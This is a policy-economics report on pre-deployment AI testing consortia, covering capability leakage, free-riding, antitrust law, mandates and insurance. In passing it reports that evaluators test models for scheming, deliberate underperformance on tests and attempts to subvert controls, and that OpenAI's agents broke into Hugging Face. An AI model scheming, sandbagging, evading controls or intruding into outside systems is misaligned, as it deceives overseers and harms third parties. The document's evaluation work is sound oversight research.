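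| Government tests of o1 | OpenAI | Model access for American and British institutes | Yes | Tested before release in December 2024 |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic, with Faculty; OpenAI, with four evaluators | Internal access, on separate terms at each company | Possible, depending on the terms | Access and publication terms still under discussion in October 2026 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | A commitment to independent evaluation | Not specified | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

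## Would joining a pre-deployment testing consortium pay for a leading developer?

A leading developer that wants others to test its unreleased model can give the model to its rivals, run tests the whole industry has agreed on, or give it to a separate body. In the worked example below, the leader does best by using a separate body and refusing its rivals. Leading developers have behaved roughly this way, though fear of revealing too much to competitors is only one possible reason.

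### Rivals test each other's unreleased models

A rival that tests whether a model can break into a well-defended network also sees how well the model plans, writes code and recovers from mistakes, all abilities that customers will pay for. Training methods are harder to learn from outside. But tests for deception work best when the tester can read the model's private reasoning, and a rival could use that text to train a cheaper imitation. The rival can also guess from the request to begin testing that a release is near.

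In return, the developer gets a tester that may be able to run tests few other outsiders can. To estimate what a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for this. Outside experts therefore reviewed OpenAI's methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations, but another leading developer could have repeated the retraining.

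OpenAI and Anthropic would decide how much outsiders learned. They published their results in 2025, when the models were already on sale. If they tested unreleased models, they would probably wait until release to publish, and might leave out faults they had not yet fixed.

### Every company runs the same tests

If each company runs a common set of tests on its own model and shares the results, rivals see the scores but don't get to use the model, so they can't copy its answers or explore what else it can do. Some scores, such as those on hacking tests, still show how good a model is, while a test of whether it deceives its users reveals less of commercial value. Companies could hide their release dates by reporting on a fixed schedule.

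The weakness of this design is that each company evaluates its own models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust such self-assessment, and that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. A fixed set of tests also misses problems its designers didn't anticipate, whereas a rival with access to the model can follow up on a strange answer.

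Outsiders may gain more from this design than from the others. If the consortium publishes its tests, any developer can run them, so β for the tests themselves is close to 1. A company that stays out misses only the members' scores, from which it could learn little about its own model. Publication also has a drawback for members, because a developer can train its model on the published tests and get a good score without making the model safer.

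### A separate body tests everyone

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, comes closest to a pre-deployment testing consortium. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it unreleased models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, 2026). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

Developers' contracts with private testers show more clearly what a separate body might learn and reveal. Brundage and colleagues describe most such contracts as written case by case and rarely public, but OpenAI published parts of its own in 2025. Its testers sign confidentiality agreements, may use confidential information only in their work for OpenAI, and need written approval before they publish. A model's test outputs are confidential if OpenAI has not released that version by the planned publication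 date. Findings about an early version could therefore stay secret even after the finished model is on sale. One clause ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

These terms come with considerable access. Before GPT-5's release, testers received early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own results. Some also received versions without the usual safeguards, or could read the model's private reasoning. OpenAI says the reasoning helped testers identify scheming and cases in which a model deliberately did badly on a test.

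The evaluators OpenAI chose in November 2026 will see more. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and use inside the company. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

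Rivals and the public will see little of what OpenAI's outside evaluators find. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's agreement forbids it to publish any results about internal-only models. OpenAI can also request redactions, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Both evaluators can say publicly how such limits affected their conclusions.

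When a developer protects its secrets, evaluators also learn less about safety. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the limits on evaluators' access to staff, who can point out what the evaluators have missed. She adds that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

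Under terms like OpenAI's, a common tester would spread little knowledge among developers, so β would be close to zero. An evaluator that found a new kind of fault at OpenAI could not use any confidential details in its work at Anthropic. Each company would in effect be getting a private inspection from the same inspector. For the arrangement to work as a research joint venture, the companies would have to let the tester share what it learned about safety with all of them.

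### Adding capability leakage to the illustration

In the earlier illustration without competition, membership cost a company nothing apart from its research. Suppose now that a member also loses ℓ for each partner that sees its model, measured like the other payoffs in units of b²/c. In a group of k it loses ℓ(k − 1), and it would avoid that loss by leaving. It stays if

$$\frac{k^2}{2} + \beta(n-k) - \ell(k-1) \ge \frac{1}{2} + \beta(k-1)^2 + \beta(n-k).$$

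The β(n − k) terms cancel again, and dividing by k − 1 leaves

$$\frac{k+1}{2} - \beta(k-1) \ge \ell.$$

The left-hand side is the largest loss per partner that a member will accept. The table gives this limit for groups of two to six. All the numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for real companies.

| | 2 members | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
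| β = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| β = 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 |

When β is 0.75, the largest stable group has five members if ℓ is zero but only three if ℓ is 0.5. If ℓ is above 0.75, not even a pair will form.

Leakage can keep a company out even if nobody has refused it and it has nothing to gain from free-riding. Suppose β is zero, so outsiders learn nothing from a consortium. The limit on ℓ for a pair is then 1.5, and two companies above it will each work alone to protect their secrets. Neither open membership nor tighter control over what outsiders learn would change their decision.

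The illustration counts leakage only as a loss, but a member also learns about its partners' models. In the opening example, two companies with equally valuable discoveries both earned more after swapping them. So ℓ should be a company's loss from leakage minus its gain from its partners' secrets, and it could be close to zero when the companies' secrets are about equally valuable.

### Why a useful consortium may never start

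When β is below one half, the limits in the table rise with the size of the group. A member loses the same ℓ for each partner, but members of a larger group do more research, so each partner contributes more. A consortium can then be stable once it is large but impossible to build up one company at a time. The next table shows this for four companies, with β at 0.25 and ℓ at 1.5.

| Members | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Total payoff |
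|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 3.50 | none left | 14.00 |

Two companies that formed a consortium would each earn 1.00, less than the 1.25 they earn without one. A third company would earn 1.75 whether or not it joined them, and only the fourth would clearly gain by joining. So no pair forms, and the other companies have no consortium to join. But if all four joined at once, each would earn 3.50, and none would leave, because a company outside a group of three earns only 2.75.

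The liability that Ehsan describes creates a similar problem, because the first company to accept a rival's tests takes on a legal risk that the others avoid by staying out.

A separate tester reduces leakage in a large group. If five companies test one another's models, each model goes to four rivals, making 20 disclosures. With a common tester, there are only five. If each company loses ℓ only once, regardless of the group's size, the largest stable group at β = 0.75 and ℓ = 0.5 has four members instead of three. At β = 0.25 and ℓ = 1.5, a pair still won't form, but a group of three is no longer close to breaking up, because each member gains 3 from the others' research and loses 1.5. These results assume that the tester shares its safety findings with every member.

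### What a leader gains and loses

A leading developer might welcome a separate tester but refuse a rival, because the rival could use what it learns to lower its own costs. The earlier illustration assumed identical companies. In this example, the price is still 100 minus total output, but the leader is about to release a model with a unit cost of 28, and its only competitor has a unit cost of 34. Over the next year, the leader will earn 676 and the follower 400. If the follower learns enough from testing the leader's model to lower its unit cost to 32, the leader's profit falls by about 34 and the follower's rises by about 55.

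Suppose also that an accident would cost the leader 1,000, and that the follower's tests would lower the chance of one by five percentage points. The tests would then be worth 50 to the leader, so allowing them would leave it 16 better off than having no outside testing.

But the leader could instead use a separate testing body that leaks nothing. That body might find most of the same faults and lower the chance of an accident by three percentage points, which is worth 30 to the leader. The follower's tests would then lower it by only two more points. That reduction would be worth 20, but the tests would still cost 34, so the leader would refuse them. If an accident would also cost the public 5,000, those two points would spare the public an expected loss of 100, which the leader does not count.

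Delay is another cost. Until the new model comes out, both companies have a unit cost of 34 and earn 484 a year, so each month of delay costs the leader 16. It stood to gain the same amount from the follower's tests when there was no separate body.

The follower gains 7 from every month the leader waits, so it has a reason to test slowly and to describe doubtful faults as serious. The leader could not easily ignore even a weak warning, because it would face the liability Musk described if an accident followed. A separate body does not gain from delay, though it may still be slow if understaffed.

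### Close followers and open-weight developers

Mutual testing generally suits a follower better than a leader, because a follower has less to hide and more to learn. The exception is a close follower whose next model will be the best on the market. When that model is ready for testing, the follower has the most valuable secret and the same reasons to refuse as a leader.

Two companies that often overtake each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic may, could find it easier to agree to test several future models than to test only the next one. They would probably know which of them had more to lose from a single test, whereas over several tests each would expect to be ahead some of the time.

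An open-weight developer, which lets anyone download and run its models, reveals a model's capabilities on the day of release. Early testing reveals them only a few weeks sooner, so the developer's ℓ may be small, although it can still have training methods and data to protect. Testing is also worth more to such a developer because it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, whereas the companies in Choi and colleagues' model can limit the damage by withdrawing an unsafe system.

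However, an open model is harder to make safe enough to pass a pre-deployment test. Users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a realistic test has to assume that some will, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. If a consortium made passing such a test a condition of release, it could block the open release of a model that would have been safe to sell through an API. An open-weight developer may therefore risk little by sharing its results but a lot by accepting a common standard for release. Waiting for the result also delays its release, as it does a leader's.

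### Does leakage explain who has joined?

If companies choose which testing arrangements to join based on how much information could leak to rivals, leading developers should be most willing to use a separate tester and least willing to show one another unreleased models. The record fits this prediction, since five companies give unreleased models to CAISI, but rivals are known to have tested only each other's released models.

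Government pressure would produce much the same pattern. A company trying to reassure the government or the public would also choose a separate tester, since approval from a fellow AI developer would be less convincing. Tom's Hardware reports that the companies' agreements with CAISI came a day after news that the Trump administration was considering compulsory reviews before release. OpenAI chose its four evaluators after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and ITPro quotes the company as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord.

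Antitrust law may also have discouraged mutual testing. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to released ones for fear of attracting regulators' attention. US authorities had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies less sure of what the law allowed. Felstead also quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine whether and how AI companies can work together on safety standards.

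OpenAI seems less worried about antitrust law. In September 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. His statement weakens the argument that antitrust concerns keep developers out of joint testing. But those concerns could still have deterred developers in 2025, and could still deter them from exchanging unreleased models, which reveals more than discussing standards does.

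OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not sign the 2026 agreement, and this is harder to explain by leakage. The agreement's limits on access should have kept ℓ small, and in the illustration, a pair with a small ℓ forms.

A dispute with SpaceX suggests that OpenAI worries about what a rival might do with its released models, but that a contract can resolve that worry. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which Musk's company SpaceX had bought. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms. By December, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the two companies had agreed to continue the supply, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their answers. But a supply contract brings in revenue, whereas a mutual testing agreement would bring none and could create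 a record of faults. Liability may therefore explain the failure of such an agreement better than leakage does.

Developers that are behind should like mutual testing more than leaders do. Two of its best-known supporters, Musk (whose company develops the Grok models) and Microsoft's Suleyman, come from companies that most observers would place behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Their support is weak evidence, though, because praising the idea does not commit a company to joining, and Microsoft has other reasons to favour it. Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27%, and it has also invested in Anthropic, so an accident at either would hurt it. He adds that Microsoft could profit from selling externally checked models if regulators required such checks.

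No group of rivals tests unreleased models together. The starting problem would explain this, but so would leakage too high for a group of any size to be worth joining. Distinguishing these explanations would require seeing whether four or five companies would accept an agreement that took effect only once all of them had signed, and no such offer is publicly known.

Free-riding is also hard to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic published their results in 2025, so β was close to 1. In the illustration, at most three companies take part when β is that high. Two took part, which fits the illustration, but the same thing would have happened if no other company had been interested.

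Tom's Hardware lists five companies that work with CAISI, and Meta is not one of them. If Meta behaved like the open-weight developer described above, it would have little to lose by letting a government body test its models in confidence. It may see no benefit in the tests, or object to standards that could follow from them.

### Missing measurements

No estimates of β or ℓ for safety testing appear to have been published. A single value of β would be of limited use anyway, because a published test reaches every developer while a finding about an internal model may reach none. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, primary research in particular is likely to have large spillovers, but nobody knows how much of the safety research still needed will be primary.

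Estimating ℓ requires knowing how much sooner a rival catches up after testing a model, and how much profit the model's developer loses as a result. Companies are reluctant to show rivals their unreleased models, which suggests that they expect some loss but doesn't show how large it would be. How long joint testing would delay a release is also unknown.

The biggest unknown may be how many serious faults a rival would find after a separate body had finished testing. The 2025 exchange mostly confirmed problems the companies already knew about, but it may be a poor guide because it involved released models and limited access. In the example, the leader refused the follower's tests because they lowered the chance of an accident by only two more percentage points. If they had lowered it by four, the leader would have gained 6 by accepting.

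## What could bring membership closer to the welfare optimum?

A measure to increase membership has to match the reason companies are outside the consortium. A rule that forces the consortium to admit every applicant won't bring in a company that never wanted to join, for example, and a subsidy won't help one that the members have turned away. Some measures also solve one problem but make another worse.

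### Opening a consortium to applicants

Open membership is the obvious remedy if members are refusing newcomers. In the five-firm example with γ at 285, three members kept out two firms that wanted to join. Under open membership both would join, and total surplus is highest with all five inside. With γ at 20, all five would also join, one more than the optimum of four, but total surplus would still rise from 5,237 to 5,502.

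Open membership would leave the founders worse off. With γ at 20, each of three founders earns 343 if they can refuse newcomers and 299 if they can't, compared with 266 if there is no venture. If setting up the venture costs each founder 50, founders who can refuse newcomers gain about 28 each and go ahead. Under open membership each would lose about 17, so nobody founds the venture. If latecomers pay an equal share of the set-up costs, the cost per firm falls to 30 and each founder gains about 3. An open consortium may therefore need a joining fee that covers each newcomer's share of the set-up costs.

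In the models, open membership may also lead members to share less of their work, as Bourreau and colleagues found. When results leak widely, open membership can break up a large group, because its members can leave for a smaller one that cannot refuse them.

Entry criteria can also exclude a company as surely as a refusal. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model influences when a competitor can release one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, similarly objected in September 2026 that calls for stricter safety could let the leading laboratories write the rules for everyone else, according to Infocom. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily complained about foreign developers' exclusion, calling the American companies' plans a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced",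 as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Membership criteria would be harder to abuse if they depended on what a company's models can do, and if someone other than the members applied them and heard appeals.

### Paying companies to take part

A subsidy can give free-riders a reason to join, but its form matters more than its size. The table uses the earlier illustration without competition, with six companies and all results leaking (β = 1). Total payoff is net of the cost to taxpayers.

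| Measure | Members | Total research | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 | 57 |
| Government pays half of members' research costs | 3 | 21 | 70.5 |
| Government pays half of everyone's research costs | 3 | 24 | 84 |
| Government pays each member 8 for belonging | 6 | 36 | 108 |
| Members limit leaks to 70% of results | 6 | 36 | 108 |
| Law requires membership, but each company sets its own budget | 6 | 6 | 33 |

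If the government pays half of members' research costs, they do twice as much research, but no one else joins. The extra research is worth more to members, but outsiders get it free. A flat payment for membership brings every company in if it covers the extra 7.5 that the sixth would otherwise earn by staying out. But the government would spend 48, half of it on three companies that would have joined anyway. A company could also take the money and send its weakest staff, though the illustration rules this out by assuming that members follow a joint budget.

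Reserving results for members costs the government nothing. Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure, offers an unusually strong incentive to join. According to an AI Central article, members get exclusive access to a preview of the model. But the article cites an argument that this might violate antitrust law. A more valuable benefit also gives members more reason to keep competitors out.

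Keeping some safety findings secret is also poor policy. If a consortium finds a flaw that many models share and tells only its members, other developers' customers remain exposed. The consortium could publish urgent warnings and reserve its testing software, staff help and detailed results for members.

Compulsory membership may disappoint if the law lets each company choose its own research budget, as the last row of the table shows. Each company then considers only its own benefit, and the six together do half as much research as they would with three willing members. A mandate would therefore have to set contributions as well.

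### Agreements that wait for enough signatures

A consortium may also fail to start because the first members would lose by joining. In the four-company example from the previous section, all four companies would gain by joining together, but no two would form a pair. An agreement that takes effect only after three companies have signed would solve this. A company that signs loses nothing if too few others do. If exactly two others sign, a third signature raises the company's payoff from 1.25 to 1.75, and if three others sign, a fourth raises it from 2.75 to 3.50. All four therefore have reason to sign. A threshold of two would be riskier, because a company could end up in a pair that gives each member only 1.00.

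Such a clause can also prevent free-riding, but only with a higher threshold. In the six-company illustration, a company earns 25.5 if it stays out while the other five cooperate, and 18 if it joins them. If the agreement requires all six signatures, a company would earn only 5.5 by refusing, so it signs. If five signatures are enough, five companies sign and earn 13.5 each, while the sixth stays out and earns 25.5.

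The clause also has to keep working after the agreement starts. Any of the six would gain by leaving unless its departure ended the agreement, and the other five might not end it, since they would earn 13.5 by continuing and only 5.5 by stopping. Requiring unanimity also lets one company with unusually valuable secrets block everyone else. A threshold slightly below the full number of leading developers would be safer for an AI consortium, even if it let one of them free-ride.

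### Giving the models to a separate tester

If companies stay out because of capability leakage, a separate tester with secure access can reduce that leakage, while payments and thresholds only compensate for it. In the same four-company example, each member of a full group earns 3.50 when the companies test one another's models and 6.50 when each reveals its model only once, to a common tester. Two companies would still not form a group on their own, so the tester works best combined with the signature threshold.

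Tight security can make membership more exclusive. In Atallah's model, members admitted fewer firms when less of their research reached outsiders. A tester that protects its findings well therefore also needs an open-membership rule. It must be free to share safety findings with all members while keeping the details of each AI model to itself.

### Sharing findings under American antitrust law

Legal risk, like leakage, can deter a company from joining. In the United States, the risk depends mostly on what the companies agree to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms.

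The law that encouraged the research ventures described earlier, now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, including experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks companies that jointly designed tests for dangerous behaviour, or exchanged technical benchmarks, would probably qualify. The guarantee applies to companies that make or carry out a contract, so researchers who swap results informally may not be protected.

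The Act does not protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require, and it excludes agreements that restrict what a member sells. Testing unreleased models comes close to an unprotected exchange because, as Felstead notes, a rival with access to such a model might infer commercially sensitive information that nobody disclosed. Capability leakage is therefore a legal problem as well as a commercial one, and using a separate tester reduces both problems.

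Safety may also count for less under the rule of reason than companies expect. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of unnamed antitrust experts, one expert said that courts and agencies arguably cannot excuse harm to competition because of other kinds of benefit. The expert cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding competitively and claimed that the ban protected the public from unsafe work. Companies defending a joint testing programme would probably do better to show that it makes products more reliable or avoids duplicated work than to argue that safety justifies less competition.

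### Jointly limiting output

An agreement to slow AI development carries much more legal risk than an agreement to do safety research together. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by lawyers at Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court could see the promise to slow down as a restriction of output. Dario Amodei's proposal of September 2026 included steps to slow development, such as limits on the computing power that companies use for training.

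Felstead compares four versions of Alaga and Schuett's proposed scheme, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Who decides that others pause? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company, without any agreement | Little |
| Companies, by contract with one another | High, because courts may condemn it per se |
| A common auditor, through separate contracts | High, with a better argument for the rule of reason |
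| The law | None for companies that comply |

The argument for the common auditor relies on an analogy with sport. Clubs must agree on rules before they can sell a match, so courts judge those agreements by the rule of reason. The analogy seems weak because companies already sell AI models without agreeing to pause.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A company can stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to accept the help, which could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

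### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued in 2000. These included "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed collaborations were lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

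The agencies withdrew the guidelines, saying they relied on outdated policy and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The comment period closed in May, and AI Central reported afterward that they had not issued one.

Restoring the old guidelines would do little for a large safety consortium. The research zone required at least three independent efforts outside the venture, so in an industry of five leading developers it would have covered a venture of two but not one of three or more. Falling outside the zone didn't make a venture illegal, but the zone gave the least legal assurance to the larger groups that do better in the models. New guidelines would have to mention safety research specifically, as Felstead recommends.

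### Who wants an exemption?

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the antitrust waiver Amodei asked for as a narrow one, covering coordination on safety measures. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver in his company's talks with Anthropic and Google, and cited airlines as an example of rivals that help one another on safety.

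Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because they seem to be discussing different activities. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would slow development are "legally challenging". Lehane was describing talks that appeared to concern safety cooperation and not a broader agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The distinction became less clear in October, when *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

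Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the department was considering new guidance. Woodward's model was a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

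Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration can change it. The division's leadership was also due to change, since President Trump had nominated Adam Candeub in July to run it, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, largely through public statements made on a single day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat parallel behaviour alone as a violation, so the plaintiffs will probably need more than public statements by three rivals' leaders agreeing with Amodei's essay.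 The suit does not target joint testing, but a company's lawyers may still advise it to avoid meetings with rivals while the case continues.

### Four ways to change the rules

Felstead's November 2025 paper proposes four changes, two by Congress and two by the agencies. Congress could amend the research act to permit output restrictions that are linked to a specific risk, temporary, and open to review. This is the only proposal aimed mainly at pauses, and also the most dangerous, because regulators would have to distinguish pauses made for safety from those that merely suit the developers.

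Congress could instead exempt the exchange of information about dangerous models from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would do this while still letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had a similar bill, covering information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. Such a law would make warnings safer to share, but might not cover giving a rival an unreleased model.

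The antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research, or the companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says how it would respond to a specific plan. A review suits joint testing because the companies can describe exactly who will see what information. But the process is slow and laborious, and the companies must bring their plan to the regulator before they know how it will respond.

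Any exemption involves a trade-off, because there is evidence that research ventures can help rivals collude. Suppose that, in the earlier example of five companies with discoveries to share, an exemption would enlarge a venture from three members to five but might also let them collude completely. Total surplus would rise on average if the chance of collusion were below about 64%, but customers would gain only if it were below about 24%. A narrow exemption for sharing test results is therefore easier to justify than one that also lets companies discuss launches.

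The European Union's Regulation 2023/1066 similarly exempts many research agreements from the ban on anticompetitive agreements, on the reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%, and the exemption does not cover agreements that limit output or sales. A consortium of all the leading developers would probably exceed that share and have to justify its agreements case by case.

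### Making outside testing compulsory

In September 2026, OpenAI backed two federal proposals that would make testing less voluntary. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require laboratories to submit new models to independent evaluators, Infocom reports. The other, which Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting, would let the Secretary of Commerce test new models before release. In June, Amodei had gone further in wanting the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Bills to require testing before release had not become law by late 2026, Tam reported.

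Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate the models and to reduce and report on the risks. It sets a common minimum without requiring developers to pool their research.

A law that requires testing can increase membership of a consortium even if it doesn't mention consortia, because companies can no longer go untested. Suppose a company would gain 30 from a common tester making its model safer, but lose 45 through delay and leakage. It would be 15 worse off, so it stays out. Now suppose the law requires some outside test, and a private evaluator would bring a gain of 20 and a loss of 40. The company would be 20 worse off with the evaluator but only 15 worse off with the common tester, so it chooses the common tester.

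But if the law also accepts a lenient evaluator that brings benefits of 5 and costs 10, the company will choose that one and lose only 5. A mandate therefore needs a minimum standard for tests and evaluators. It also needs a rule about sharing results, since a company can satisfy a testing law and keep the results private.

Mandates have a clear legal advantage, because a company that pauses when the law requires it is not making an agreement with its rivals. But they could hurt smaller developers if larger ones shape the rules. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares compulsory AI testing to letting makers of patented drugs design the approval process for cheaper copies. Applying a mandate only to models above a capability threshold would spare most small developers, but not one that had built a very capable model.

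### Insurance as a private regulator

An insurer that covers several developers could also act as their common tester. It would want fewer accidents, would not compete with the developers, and could spread good practice among them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers sometimes reduce harm by inspecting their customers, funding safety research and charging careless firms more. Its author works for an AI underwriting company, which would presumably benefit if the idea were widely adopted.

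The effect of mandatory liability insurance depends on how the insurer sets the premium. In the previous section, the leading developer refused its rival's tests because they would cost it 34 and reduce its own expected losses by only 20, though they would reduce the public's by 100. If the developer were legally liable for the public's losses and had to insure against them, accepting the tests would lower a premium that fully reflected the risk by 100. Including the 20 it would save in its own losses and subtracting the cost of 34, the developer would gain 86.

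If the premium didn't depend on what the developer did, the tests would still save the developer only 20, and it would refuse them. If the policy also covered the developer's own losses at a fixed premium, the developer would have no financial reason to accept even a free test. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

Insurers have no long record of catastrophic AI accidents from which to calculate premiums. Competition can also lead them to underprice risk to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. The paper proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised mutual insurer that the developers own. Each member would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to care about their safety and to share research.

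A mutual also brings back some of the problems of a consortium. Its owners would be rivals who might want to exclude a risky newcomer, and its inspectors would know all the owners' secrets. With only a few members, one catastrophe could cost more than the mutual had collected. According to the paper, such an insurer would be unlikely to form without government intervention, so this private alternative would still depend on a law.

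### A matchmaker that charges for danger

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a self-funding body that would arrange deals in which AI companies share computing power, data and some technical discoveries. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on safety research. A Pigouvian fee equals the harm that a transaction does to others. Here the harm is that cooperation speeds up development and leaves less time to make AI safe.

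The proposal builds on a 2025 model by Tan in which two companies may race to release a system even though both expect a loss. Suppose releasing first costs 10, the follower gets a quarter of the market, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each company 100. If a safe system is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 14, so both would rather lead and they race. Tan calls the range of values for a safe system in which this happens the "Suicide Region". In this example it runs from 25 to 50, and it disappears once the chance that the system is safe reaches 95%. Kapelko's fund is meant to raise that chance before any company is ready to release.

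Companies can choose whether to use the matchmaker. Suppose a deal is worth 20 to two companies together, and arranging it themselves would cost 12. If the matchmaker charges 8, each company gains 6 by using it and 4 by dealing directly, so both use it. Kapelko argues that they would not bypass the matchmaker later, because it would exclude them from future deals.

The fee should equal the harm a deal adds, but it also has to be low enough that the companies don't avoid it by dealing directly. If the deal adds 15 to the expected harm, the correct fee is 15, but the companies can deal directly for 12 and pay the fund nothing. Companies are more likely to avoid the fee when their cooperation is more dangerous. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are expensive and cites Felstead's paper as an estimate of the cost, but that paper surveys legal issues and doesn't measure the cost. The threat of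 exclusion may also be weaker than the calculation implies, because two companies that have learned to work together could continue without the matchmaker and would lose only its introductions to others.

The fund could also make things worse, because some safety research helps developers build more capable models. Kapelko shows that above a critical share of such research, a larger fund cannot make safety outpace capabilities. Under a stricter version of the calculation, a large enough fund backfires if any of its work advances capabilities. The matchmaker would therefore need a reliable way to identify such research, and Kapelko accepts that one does not fully exist.

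A more basic limitation of the matchmaker as a remedy for low membership is that companies could join without testing one another's models or sharing what their own safety teams had found. They would join to share resources that improve their models, and their fees would fund the safety research. Participants would also vote on admissions, so rivals could still keep a company out.
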